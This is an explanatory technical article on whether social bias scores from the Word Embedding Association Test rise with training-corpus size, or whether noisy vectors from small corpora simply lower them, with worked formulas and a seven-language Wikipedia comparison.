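# Training-corpus size and social bias in word embeddings

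## Word vectors, the bias test and the two explanations

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, a list of usually a few hundred numbers. An algorithm learns the table from which words appear near each other in a corpus (a large body of text). Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so *cello* should end up close to *violin* and far from *grenade*. Researchers also call these embeddings static because each word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Later language models compute a new vector for a word in every sentence. For much of the 2010s, static embeddings were the usual way to represent words in language software.

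Word vectors pick up stereotypes along with the other associations in their training text. If a corpus mentions women near *homemaker* more often than near *programmer*, the vectors reflect that. Several studies, most from between 2016 and 2023, report stronger stereotypes in embeddings from larger corpora, and there are two competing explanations. The size explanation is that a larger corpus puts more stereotype into the vectors. The quality explanation is that a small corpus gives noisy vectors, and noise hides any association, whether it links women with homemaking or flowers with pleasantness. If the quality explanation is right, a low bias score from a small corpus doesn't show that the text was fair.

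### From text to vectors

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, show with the words *ice* and *steam* how meaning can come out of counting. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens (running words), the probability of finding *solid* near *ice* was 8.9 times the probability of finding it near *steam*. For *gas* the ratio was 0.085. For *water*, which goes with both, and *fashion*, which goes with neither, it was close to 1. Their algorithm, also called GloVe, first counts how often each word j occurs near each word i, and then looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

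$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j = \log X_{ij}$$

Here X is the count, the w's are the vectors of the word and its neighbour, and each b is a single number that accounts for how common a word is. Small counts are unreliable, so GloVe gives them less weight.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the word2vec software. It moves through the corpus and adjusts the vectors to improve prediction, without building a table of counts. The skip-gram version predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself, and the CBOW version (continuous bag of words) predicts the middle word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. Pennington and colleagues argue that counting and prediction differ less than they seem to, since both draw on the same co-occurrence statistics.

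*Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced a third algorithm, fastText. It extends skip-gram by building each word's vector as the sum of a vector for the word itself and vectors for every run of three to six characters in it, such as *whe*, *her* and *ere* in *where*. If a word appears in the corpus only once, or never, fastText can still build its vector using the character runs it shares with more common words.

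To compare two vectors, researchers nearly always use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have a length of 5, and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1 whatever their lengths, vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

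### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment in which people respond faster when pairing concepts they find similar than concepts they find different. The WEAT uses cosine similarity between word vectors instead of response time.

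The test uses four lists of words. Two are target lists, such as maths words (X: *algebra*, *geometry*, ...) and arts words (Y: *poetry*, *dance*, ...). The other two are attribute lists, such as male terms (A: *man*, *brother*, ...) and female terms (B: *woman*, *sister*, ...). Many words have several meanings, so any single pair is a noisy measure. Caliskan and colleagues use lists to average out the noise.

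The calculation starts with the association of one target word w, defined as w's mean cosine similarity with the male terms minus its mean cosine similarity with the female terms.

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

A positive value means that the word lies closer to the male terms. The test statistic, S, adds up these associations over the maths words and subtracts the total for the arts words. With n words in each target list, that comes to

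$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ s(x_i, A, B) - s(y_i, A, B) \right]$$

The effect size, which most studies report as "the bias", uses means in place of sums and divides by the standard deviation of the associations of all the target words together:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

In a toy example with two words in each target list, the maths words have associations of 0.12 and 0.08, and the arts words have associations of −0.04 and 0.00. The means are 0.10 and −0.02, so the numerator is 0.12. The mean of all four values is 0.04, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.016. Dividing that by four and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.063, and an effect size of 1.90. Dividing by three instead gives the sample standard deviation, 0.073, and an effect size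 of 1.64.

Caliskan and colleagues do not specify which version of the standard deviation they mean; *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample version. The choice matters little for lists of realistic length. In the real maths and arts test, which has eight words on each side, the two versions differ by about 3 percent. With the population version and lists of equal length, the effect size lies between −2 and 2. A negative value means the association is reversed, which in this test means the arts words are closer to the male terms.

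The effect size does not depend on the absolute size of the associations. Dividing all four toy values by ten leaves it at 1.90, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. The effect size falls when associations vary more among target words in the same list, so noise in the vectors can lower it by adding such variation.

A permutation test then checks whether an arbitrary split of the same words would give as large a value of S. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal halves in every possible way, and computes S for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a larger S than the real one. Four words allow six divisions, with S values of 0.24, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.24. The real division gives the highest value, 0.24, but a random division would do so one time in six. The toy result is therefore well short of significance at the usual 0.05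 threshold, even though its effect size is near the maximum. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that in real tests, too, a large effect size does not guarantee significance. Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 divisions, so much smaller p-values are possible.

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that a significant WEAT result can confirm that an embedding contains a stereotype, but a non-significant one cannot establish that the stereotype is absent. This matters when comparing corpora of different sizes, because non-significant results are common in small corpora. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) therefore advises reading WEAT scores with some scepticism. A constant overestimate would cancel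 out when one compares a large corpus with a small one, but it is not obvious that the overestimate is constant.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to ready-made GloVe vectors from a web crawl of 840 billion tokens, and reproduced every human finding that they tried. Male names lay closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. The effect size was 1.06 for maths against arts, and 1.41 for European American against African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words. They also tested associations that nobody minds, and found that flowers lay closer to pleasant words than insects did (1.50), and musical instruments closer than weapons (1.53). They included these non-social tests to validate the method, as psychologists had done with the same pairs in the original experiment. In the dispute about corpus size, these tests can also be used to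 measure how well an embedding captures associations in general.

### Similarity benchmarks

A more direct way to measure vector quality is to compare the vectors with human judgement. A similarity benchmark is a list of word pairs or sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. Researchers compute the cosine between the vectors in each pair and correlate the cosines with the ratings. For words they normally use Spearman's correlation, which compares the two rankings and ignores the exact values. A score of 1 means the cosines rank the pairs in the same order as the human ratings.

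The best-known word benchmark is WordSim353. According to Gabrilovich (2002), *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*, 13 people rated the first 153 English pairs and 16 people rated the other 200, on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 10 for closely related or identical. The average rating was 9.15 for *money* and *cash*, 4.46 for *lad* and *brother*, and 0.92 for *stock* and *jaguar*. On this benchmark, Pennington and colleagues report a correlation of 0.658 for GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion tokens and 0.759 for vectors trained on 42 billion. MEN is larger, with 3,000 pairs. Its raters saw two pairs at a time and picked the more closely related one, rather than giving absolute scores. Each pair went through 50 such comparisons.

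For sentences, a common source is *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017), a competition in which research teams predicted the similarity of sentence pairs in several languages. It uses Pearson's correlation, which is calculated from the actual similarity scores. Static embeddings have no vector for a sentence, so *AraWEAT* (2020), a study of bias in Arabic embeddings by Lauscher, Takieddin and colleagues, averages the vectors of the words in each sentence and takes the cosine between the two averages. *Linear Transformations for Cross-lingual Semantic Textual Similarity* (2018) reports that the Arabic set has 250 pairs. With that many pairs, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so a small difference between two embeddings is weak evidence that one is better.

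Benchmarks also differ in what they measure. WordSim353 mixes similarity with relatedness. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) note in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* that its raters scored *cup* and *coffee* above *car* and *train*. A later benchmark, SimLex-999, counts only similarity, and gives *clothes* and *closet* 1.96, against 8.00 in WordSim353. Faruqui and colleagues also cite evidence that benchmark scores correlate only weakly with how useful the vectors are in tasks such as sentiment analysis. That objection is weaker for bias research, because a WEAT compares cosines. A benchmark that checks cosines against human judgement at least tests the property that a WEAT uses, though on different words.

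### What each explanation predicts

In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) state the size explanation most clearly. They expected the amount of bias to be proportional to the size of the corpus, because a larger corpus has more contexts in which a bias may be expressed.

A larger corpus has more contexts that express a bias, but also more that don't, and embeddings respond mainly to proportions. In GloVe, for example, duplicating the whole corpus doubles every count and raises every logarithm by the same constant, which the b terms can absorb. The old vectors fit as well as before, apart from a shift in how heavily the small counts weigh. Size alone can therefore add stereotype only if the extra text differs from the existing text or supplies associations too rare to show up in the smaller corpus. The second possibility is close to the quality explanation.

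Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues proposed the quality explanation a year later, in the Arabic study. Weaker bias in embeddings from smaller corpora, they suggested, could simply reflect poorer vectors. There is good evidence that smaller corpora produce poorer vectors. Mikolov and colleagues tested word2vec on analogy questions (*big* is to *biggest* as *small* is to what?). With vectors of 300 numbers, accuracy rose from 23.2 percent at 24 million training words to 45.9 percent at 783 million. The first doubling of the corpus added 6 percentage points and the last added about 2.

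The supplement to Caliskan and colleagues' paper gives an early hint of the same mechanism. They repeated their ten tests on word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News, roughly a tenth of the web crawl, and warned that co-occurrence statistics would be noisier for less common words, especially names. Nine of the ten tests stayed significant. The result for the pleasantness of young versus old people's names, such as *Wilbert* and *Mortimer*, fell from 1.21 to −0.08, and one of the tests on European American and African American names fell from 1.41 to 0.58. The career and family test, which is social but uses common names such as *John* and *Amy*, rose slightly, as did both non-social tests. The losses are more consistent with an effect of rare words than of social content, but the algorithm and the kind of text changed along with the corpus size, so this evidence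 is suggestive at most.

The two explanations agree on the most common observation and part ways on the others:

| Comparison | Size explanation | Quality explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social tests, larger corpus with better vectors | Scores rise | Scores rise |
| Social tests, larger corpus with equally good vectors | Scores rise | No change |
| Non-social tests, larger corpus with better vectors | No firm prediction | Scores rise along with the social tests |
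| Both kinds of test, once the vectors are good | Social scores keep rising | Both level off |

As the first row shows, a finding that bias grew with the corpus does not by itself distinguish between the two explanations. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. More text also means more contexts in which flowers are pleasant, so a defender of the size explanation could expect non-social scores to rise too. The second row is decisive, but testing it requires a measure of vector quality alongside the bias score.

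The levelling-off should begin at different corpus sizes for different algorithms. Bojanowski and colleagues trained fastText and CBOW on growing portions of Wikipedia and found that fastText's benchmark scores soon stopped improving while CBOW's kept rising. On one German benchmark, fastText scored 0.66 with 5 percent of the data, higher than CBOW's 0.62 with all of it. If the quality explanation is right, bias scores should flatten at smaller corpus sizes for fastText than for CBOW.

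### Vector quality is not text type

"Corpus quality" can mean vector quality, which is how good the vectors trained on a corpus are and can be measured with a benchmark. It can also mean how good the type of text is, with edited encyclopedia articles ranking above tweets, for example. Text type can affect both the vectors and the stereotypes, independently of corpus size.

Pennington and colleagues trained GloVe vectors on corpora of different sizes and tested them on analogies. Accuracy on grammatical analogies rose steadily with corpus size. On analogies about meaning, however, vectors from Wikipedia corpora of 1 and 1.6 billion tokens beat vectors from 4.3 billion tokens of news. The researchers attributed this to the test's many questions about cities and countries, which Wikipedia covers thoroughly.

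Text type complicates bias scores in the same way. Lauscher and Glavaš compared GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, a web crawl and a corpus of tweets, and were surprised to find the tweet vectors least biased. The maths and arts test gave 1.2 on Wikipedia, 1.1 on the web crawl and a non-significant −0.2 on the tweets. One explanation is that people on Twitter write less about maths as male and art as female. But the score on the harmless instruments and weapons test also fell, from 1.5 on Wikipedia to 1.0 on the tweets, which suggests that the tweet vectors for the test words are weaker. Lauscher and Glavaš report no similarity benchmark for the three embeddings, so their results don't show which explanation is right. A better test of corpus size would draw the small and large corpora from the same source and report a benchmark score for each.

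## How a small corpus weakens vectors and what that does to a bias score

Sahlgren and Lenci (2016), in *The Effects of Data Size and Frequency Range on Distributional Semantic Models*, trained vectors on four corpora of different sizes from one source and measured their quality, but not their bias. The corpora were the first 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of ukWaC, a crawl of British web pages with about 1.6 billion words.

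They trained seven models on each. Two were the word2vec algorithms, skip-gram and CBOW, which are small neural networks. The other five count neighbours instead of predicting them. The simplest uses a word's raw co-occurrence counts as its vector. PPMI (positive pointwise mutual information) records how far each count exceeds the count expected for two unrelated words of the same frequencies. Two models compress the PPMI table by singular value decomposition (SVD), which re-expresses it in new dimensions ordered by how much of the variation they capture. Truncated SVD keeps the top 200 dimensions, and inverted SVD keeps only the next 2,800. Random indexing assigns each word a random vector, then represents a word by the sum of its neighbours' random vectors.

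On MEN, the benchmark of 3,000 word pairs, the correlations with human judgement were as follows:

| Model | 1 million words | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw counts | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| PPMI | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Truncated SVD | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Inverted SVD | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Random indexing | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
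| Skip-gram | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| CBOW | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Every model improved with every increase in corpus size, and the two word2vec models improved most. At 1 million words they beat only the raw counts, but at 1 billion skip-gram was the best of the seven models. On multiple-choice synonym questions from the TOEFL English exam, where guessing would get 25 percent right, both word2vec models got 15 percent right after 1 million words and about 75 percent after 1 billion. On SimLex-999, the stricter similarity benchmark, skip-gram's correlation at 1 million words was 0.04 and CBOW's was 0.00. A WEAT uses only cosines, and in these small-corpus embeddings the cosines had almost nothing to do with similarity of meaning.

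Sahlgren and Lenci also grouped the test items by how often their words occur in the billion-word corpus, and compared the models trained on that corpus on each group. Skip-gram averaged 68.8 out of 100 on items whose words all occur more than about 16,800 times, 62.0 on the middle group, and 18.8 on items whose words occur fewer than 729 times. CBOW did best on the rare words, with 27.1. Inverted SVD did best on the middle group, with 69.3, but worst on the rare words, with 10.9. There were only 350 rare items, so the ranking of the models on them is uncertain, but all seven scored less than half of what they scored on the middle group.

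These results for rare words help explain the results for small corpora. *Organism* occurs 16,830 times in the billion-word corpus, which barely puts it in the most frequent group. In a typical million-word sample, it would occur about 17 times. *Prickly*, with 729 occurrences in the full corpus, would be missing from about half of such samples.

### Why word2vec does worst on little data

Sahlgren and Lenci report that word2vec does poorly on small corpora but do not explain why. Altszyler, Sigman and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative study of LSA vs Word2vec embeddings in small corpora*, believe that a model that learns by prediction needs a lot of text because it has many parameters to fit. Their experiments show word2vec's skip-gram model getting worse with less text, but do not isolate the cause. They compared skip-gram with latent semantic analysis (LSA), which counts how often each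 word occurs in each document and compresses the table by SVD. With around 10 million words of training text, skip-gram was better than LSA at grouping words into categories such as drinks and tools. As they removed documents, skip-gram's score fell steeply and LSA overtook it. A poor choice of vector length cannot explain the drop, because they used the best of seven lengths for each model at each corpus size.

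The same researchers then looked for an association they knew was in the text. Using collections of dream reports, each by a single person or group, they had two people mark whether each dream containing the word *run* involved a chase or an escape. In one collection, 69 dreams by seventh-grade girls, *run* occurred in only five dreams, and about 90 percent of those were chases. The words closest to *run* in the LSA vectors included *chased* and *hide*, but those in the skip-gram vectors had no clear connection with chasing. A bias test on those skip-gram vectors would probably also have missed a stereotype that a reader could find just as easily.

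*Comparing Predictive and Co-occurrence Based Models of Lexical Semantics* (Asr, Willits and Jones, 2016) reports a similar gap with 8.3 million words of speech to young children. The best of twenty word2vec configurations reached 74.9 percent accuracy at judging whether two nouns belonged to the same category, and a model that compressed co-occurrence counts did better.

Extra text can improve word2vec vectors even when it is off topic. *Corpus specificity in LSA and Word2vec* (2017) compares removing documents at random with removing those outside the subject of interest. Word2vec performed best with the whole corpus, whereas LSA could benefit from a more specialised corpus if its vectors also had fewer dimensions. A larger corpus might therefore raise bias scores by improving the vectors, even if the added text contains no stereotypes.

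### How few occurrences make a noisy vector

Suppose that *algebra* occurs 40 times in a small corpus, and that in this kind of writing 40 occurrences have, on average, four male terms and two female terms nearby. The actual counts vary by chance. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of infrequent events, the female terms will equal or outnumber the male terms in about 27 percent of corpora of this size. In a corpus that is equally stereotyped but ten times as large, the expected counts are 40 and 20, and this happens less than 1 percent of the time.

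Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, worked out how such errors carry over into GloVe vectors. If one holds the context vectors fixed, finding the vector of a single word becomes a regression problem. Each distinct context word supplies one equation, and the numbers in the vector are the unknowns. The uncertainty in word i's vector is then

$$\Sigma_i = \sigma_i^2 \left( \sum_{j} f(X_{ij})\, v_j v_j^{\top} \right)^{-1}$$

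where σ² measures how badly the equations fit, f is GloVe's weight for a count, and the v's are the context vectors. Every additional context word enlarges the sum in brackets, and the uncertainty shrinks because it depends on the inverse of that sum.

The formula works only for words with more distinct context words than there are numbers in the vector. In a corpus of *New York Times* articles, 96 percent of words met that condition with vectors of 50 numbers, but only 36 percent did with vectors of 300. For the other 64 percent, there are at least as many unknowns as equations. In a larger experiment on twentieth-century American English, Vallebueno and colleagues found that uncertainty fell smoothly as words became more frequent. The positions of *she* and *large* were much more certain than those of *rigs* and *illumination*.

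How many occurrences a word needs depends on how varied its contexts are. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, inserted a meaningless token at random throughout 482 million words of Wikipedia, so that it made up one word in 200. They then relabelled its occurrences as different versions of the token, each half as common as the one before. All versions had the same distribution of contexts, so with enough data their vectors should point in similar directions. But the CBOW vectors for the seventh to thirteenth versions, which ranged from roughly 19,000 occurrences down to 300, were nearly at right angles to one another, as random vectors would be.

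A token that can appear anywhere is an extreme case. When Wilson and Schakel split real words such as *protestant* and *squad* in the same way, the vectors changed direction only gradually, even at a few hundred occurrences. This change is a systematic effect of frequency, separate from random noise. They excluded anything with fewer than 128 occurrences to make sure that each vector received enough training to be meaningful, so a word that appears only a few dozen times in a small corpus would have been excluded.

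### What noise does to the effect size

Take the WEAT for maths and arts words with male and female terms. Let D be the gap between the mean associations of the two target lists, and s² the variance of the associations within each list. One list's mean lies D/2 above the overall mean and the other's D/2 below it, which adds D²/4 to the variance of all the target words together. With lists of equal length and the population standard deviation, the effect size is therefore

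$$d = \frac{D}{\sqrt{s^2 + D^2/4}}$$

Now give each target word's association an independent random error with a mean of zero and a variance of e². The errors tend to cancel out in the two means, so the expected gap is still D. But they spread out the words within each list, and the effect size becomes roughly

$$d = \frac{D}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2 + D^2/4}}$$

With D = 0.10 and s = 0.05, the effect size without noise is 0.10/√0.005, or 1.41. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 raises the total variance from 0.005 to 0.015 and lowers the effect size to 0.82. A noise standard deviation of 0.20 lowers it to 0.47. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratios between D, s and e matter.

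| Standard deviation of the noise | Effect size | Chance of a significant result with eight words per list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.41 | 98% |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 52% |
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 24% |

The last column uses a one-sided t-test with normally distributed associations, which closely approximates the permutation test. The gap between maths and arts is the same in every row, but a researcher who compared the first embedding with the third would see the effect size fall by two thirds and might conclude that the third corpus was much less biased.

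*Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) derives the corresponding result for psychology, where researchers compare groups of people on noisy tests. The paper uses Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups by the spread within them. Random error multiplies Cohen's d by the square root of the test's reliability, the share of within-group variance that is not due to error. In the table's second row, the reliability is 0.0025/0.0125, or 0.2, so Cohen's d falls by 55 percent, from 2 to 0.89. The WEAT effect size falls by only 42 percent because its denominator also includes the gap. This is why it cannot exceed 2.

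Because the score cannot exceed 2, noise reduces strong effects proportionally less than weak ones. If Caliskan and colleagues' web-crawl scores were free of noise, adding noise twice as large as the spread within each list would lower the career and family score from 1.81 to 1.38, instruments and weapons from 1.53 to 0.94, and maths and arts from 1.06 to 0.54. The non-social instruments test would lose 39 percent and the maths test 49 percent, although the relative noise was the same. With eight words per list, 0.94 would be significant but 0.54 would not. So if a non-social test still works in a small corpus and a social one fails, that does not prove that the corpus contains less stereotype. A fairer comparison would use social and non-social tests with similar scores in a good embedding.

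### Why weak associations alone don't lower the score

Noise in poor vectors lowers a WEAT score only if it affects words unequally, pushing some maths words towards the male terms and others away from them. Shrinking all associations equally doesn't change the effect size. It doesn't change the p-value either, because S shrinks by the same factor for every division of the words. The quality explanation is often stated as a claim that poor vectors record every association weakly, but that alone wouldn't lower the score.

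In *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues prove that the effect size reaches 2 or −2 only when all the words within each list have exactly the same association. If every maths word had an association of 0.001 and every arts word −0.001, the effect size would be 2, the same as with 0.3 and −0.3. They also prove that the effect size can be zero when individual words are biased. For example, if each list contains one word at 0.1 and another at −0.1, every word leans towards one gender or the other, but the two lists have the same mean.

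Schröder and colleagues tested job titles in DistilBERT, a small language model, to see whether this matters in practice. One selection of titles separated cleanly into stereotypically male and female jobs, yet it had a lower effect size than another selection in which the two groups overlapped slightly. They conclude that WEAT does not measure how large a bias is. They do not dismiss large differences between scores, however, because very low effect sizes did occur with groups that were hard to tell apart.

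Comparing raw gaps, without dividing by the standard deviation, would not solve the problem. When each vector is scaled to length 1, a single word's association cannot exceed the distance between the averages of the two attribute sets. For 25 pairs of gender words, that distance was 0.198 in one language model and 1.123 in another, so a raw gap of 0.1 would mean something quite different in each. Raw gaps also shrink when all the cosines shrink.

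### Scores from noise alone

If the target vectors contain nothing but noise, the effect size is not a small positive number. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and with short lists it can be quite large. For n words per list, its standard deviation over all equal divisions of the words is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2n - 1}}$$

whatever the individual associations are. With eight words per list that comes to 0.52, and about a third of noise-only scores would lie beyond 0.5 in one direction or the other. With 25 words it falls to 0.29. Lauscher and Glavaš's score of −0.2 for maths and arts in tweet vectors is well within the range that noise produces. *We need to talk about reliability* makes a similar point about psychological measurement: error reduces effect sizes only on average, and also makes them vary more, particularly in small samples.

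A single low bias score from a small corpus could reflect either mild stereotypes in the text or noise in the vectors. If the vectors are good and the stereotypes are mild, scores across several tests should be mostly low and positive. Scores that jump between positive and negative from one test to the next would suggest noise.

With eight words per list, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires an effect size of about 0.85, or 0.82 with the sample standard deviation. In a small corpus, then, "no significant bias" may only mean that the vectors are too noisy for the test to detect a bias. Longer lists lower the threshold, to about 0.47 with 25 words, but they may also bring in rarer words, whose vectors are noisier.

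When word lists are short, a bias score depends heavily on which words the researcher chooses. *The SAME score* (2022) compares several bias measures on small subsets of target words and on the full set. The differences between subset and full-set results were about ten times as large for WEAT as for the other measures, probably because only WEAT splits the targets into two opposing groups.

The calculation so far assumes that each target word has its own independent error. That is reasonable when the target words are rare and the attribute words are common, as with *algebra* and *he*. But an error in an attribute vector affects all the target words at once. Maths words have similar vectors, so an error in the vector for *she* tends to shift their associations in the same direction, and may shift those of arts words in another. Such an error can widen or reverse the gap between the lists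 without increasing the spread within each list. The score may then be large and significant even though noise produced it. The permutation test can't detect this, because it only reshuffles the target words and leaves the vectors unchanged.

Vallebueno and colleagues' method allows for uncertainty in the vectors. They calculated a range for the bias score, either by drawing many possible vectors for each word from its estimated distribution or by using a mathematical approximation. In their corpus of American English, the career and family test had a larger effect size than the science and arts test, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). When they measured bias against Asian surnames separately in each decade, which leaves much less text for each estimate, they found no significant trend over time. Their ranges cover only the uncertainty from sparse counts and leave out other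 sources, such as variation between training runs.

Researchers often drop rare words to avoid weak vectors, but this can change what they measure. Vallebueno and colleagues found that the estimated bias against Asian surnames was stronger for more frequent names, and suggested that this was because the most frequent ones belonged to historical figures such as Mao. Keeping only the common names would make the estimate more precise, but those names would not be representative of Asian surnames in general.

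### The number of dimensions

Bias scores also depend on the dimension of the vectors, which is how many numbers each one contains. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, studied a measure called direct bias. It uses pairs such as *he* and *she* to find a gender direction, then averages the absolute cosines between that direction and words that should be neutral, such as job titles. With skip-gram vectors from 23,000 Wikipedia articles, direct bias fell steeply towards zero as the dimension grew. The choice of dimension often affected the score more than the choice of corpus did, and could reverse whether Twitter or Wikipedia scored as more biased.

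Mirzaev and colleagues doubt that vectors with more dimensions are really less biased, because the cosines of randomly chosen word pairs shrank as well. Geometry explains this shrinkage, since the typical cosine between two random vectors is about 1 divided by the square root of the dimension, or 0.14 for 50 dimensions and 0.06 for 300. Uniform shrinkage should not affect WEAT.

But WEAT scores also vary with dimension. Rai and Awekar (2024), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained CBOW and fastText on the English Wikipedia at seven dimensions from 20 to 1,000 and ran eight tests on each embedding. With CBOW, scores tended to fall as the dimension rose in six of the eight tests, including both non-social ones, as the noise explanation would predict, since longer vectors have more numbers to estimate from the same text. The evidence is thin, though, because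 with only seven points a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 to be significant. Only two of the six correlations were, those for flowers and insects (−0.85) and for career and family (−0.84).

Scores varied much more on some tests than on others. The flowers and insects test averaged 1.12 with a standard deviation of 0.55, while the career and family test averaged 1.85 with a standard deviation of only 0.04. A score that close to 2 can't rise much, and the formula above implies that it would take a lot of noise to lower it.

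The fastText results had no consistent direction and are doubtful as a measure of Wikipedia's stereotypes. The career and family score averaged −0.49, a reversed stereotype, on the same text that gave 1.85 with CBOW. The non-social scores were also low, at 0.65 for flowers and insects and 0.45 for instruments and weapons, so the fastText vectors may have been poor. Rai and Awekar report no similarity benchmark to check this.

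Vector dimension is difficult to control when comparing corpora of different sizes. If both corpora get 300-number vectors, far more words in the small corpus will have too few contexts to pin down their vectors. Sahlgren and Lenci kept their word2vec vectors at 200 numbers throughout, which may have exaggerated the disadvantage of the smallest corpora. The fixed dimension probably doesn't explain the whole disadvantage, because skip-gram also deteriorated in Altszyler and colleagues' experiment, where the dimension could vary. Retraining on the small corpus with shorter vectors would help show whether noise had lowered its bias score. If the benchmark, social and non-social scores all rose, the original low bias score would be at least partly due to noise, because the text would not have changed.

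## Seven Wikipedias compared: where the size hypothesis was stated

Lauscher and Glavaš arrived at the size explanation by comparing languages. They machine-translated the WEAT word lists from English into German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish, and native speakers corrected the translations. They then ran the tests on seven fastText embeddings, each trained on one language's Wikipedia.

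Four of the ten English tests use American names that are mostly missing from the other languages' vocabularies, so six tests remained. Two are non-social and compare flowers with insects and instruments with weapons. Three concern gender and compare career with family, maths with arts, and science with arts. The sixth pairs physical and mental illness with words for long and short duration. Lauscher and Glavaš kept a test if the embedding had vectors for more than a fifth of the words in each list, but they do not report how many words were missing in each language.

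They also give no corpus sizes, but other studies do. In *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) counted the tokens in the German, Russian, Spanish and Italian Wikipedias of September 2017. *Robust Cross-lingual Embeddings from Parallel Sentences* (2019) gives a figure for English. In *Evaluation of Croatian Word Embeddings*, Svoboda and Beliga (2017) extracted 92 million tokens from the Croatian Wikipedia. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) gives 104 million words for a later copy of the Turkish Wikipedia. The 2017 copy was probably smaller than that, so either the Turkish or the Croatian Wikipedia could have been the smallest of the seven.

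| Language | Tokens (millions) | Flowers, insects | Instruments, weapons | Names, career | Maths, arts | Science, arts | Illness, duration | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1,792 | 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.83 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.72 | 1.56 |
| German | 1,384 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.59 | 0.46 (ns) | 0.05 (ns) | 0.82 (ns) | 0.92 |
| Russian | 824 | 1.28 | 1.46 | 1.87 | 0.59 (ns) | 0.37 (ns) | 1.73 | 1.22 |
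| Spanish | 797 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.16 | 1.71 | 1.49 |
| Italian | 703 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.10 (ns) | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Turkish | up to 104 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 1.85 | −0.88 | 1.72 | 1.09 (ns) | 0.88 |
| Croatian | 92 | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 0.72 (ns) | 0.13 (ns) | −0.40 (ns) | 0.81 |
| Rank correlation with size | | 0.43 | 0.71 | −0.22 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Here "ns" means not significant. The last row is the Spearman correlation between corpus size and score. Swapping Turkish and Croatian in the size order changes each correlation by at most 0.15.

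Lauscher and Glavaš looked mainly at the averages. Turkish and Croatian have the smallest Wikipedias and the lowest averages, which fits their conjecture that bias grows with corpus size. German has the second-largest Wikipedia but the third-lowest average, so they concluded that German texts really are less biased. The conjecture is hard to refute if low scores are attributed to corpus size when a Wikipedia is small and to fairer text when it is large.

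The correlation of 0.75 is also not statistically significant, because with only seven languages a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79. The published Turkish average appears to be a mistake, since the six Turkish scores average 0.97, not 0.88. With 0.97, Turkish scores higher than German and the correlation falls to 0.61.

### The correlation is strongest on a harmless test

In the gender tests, the three correlations with corpus size are weak (−0.22, 0.21 and −0.04), although stronger ones would be expected if larger corpora put more stereotype into the vectors. The highest correlation, 0.71, is for instruments and weapons, where the two small Wikipedias have the lowest scores. None of these correlations is significant on its own, but the pattern fits the quality explanation better than the size explanation.

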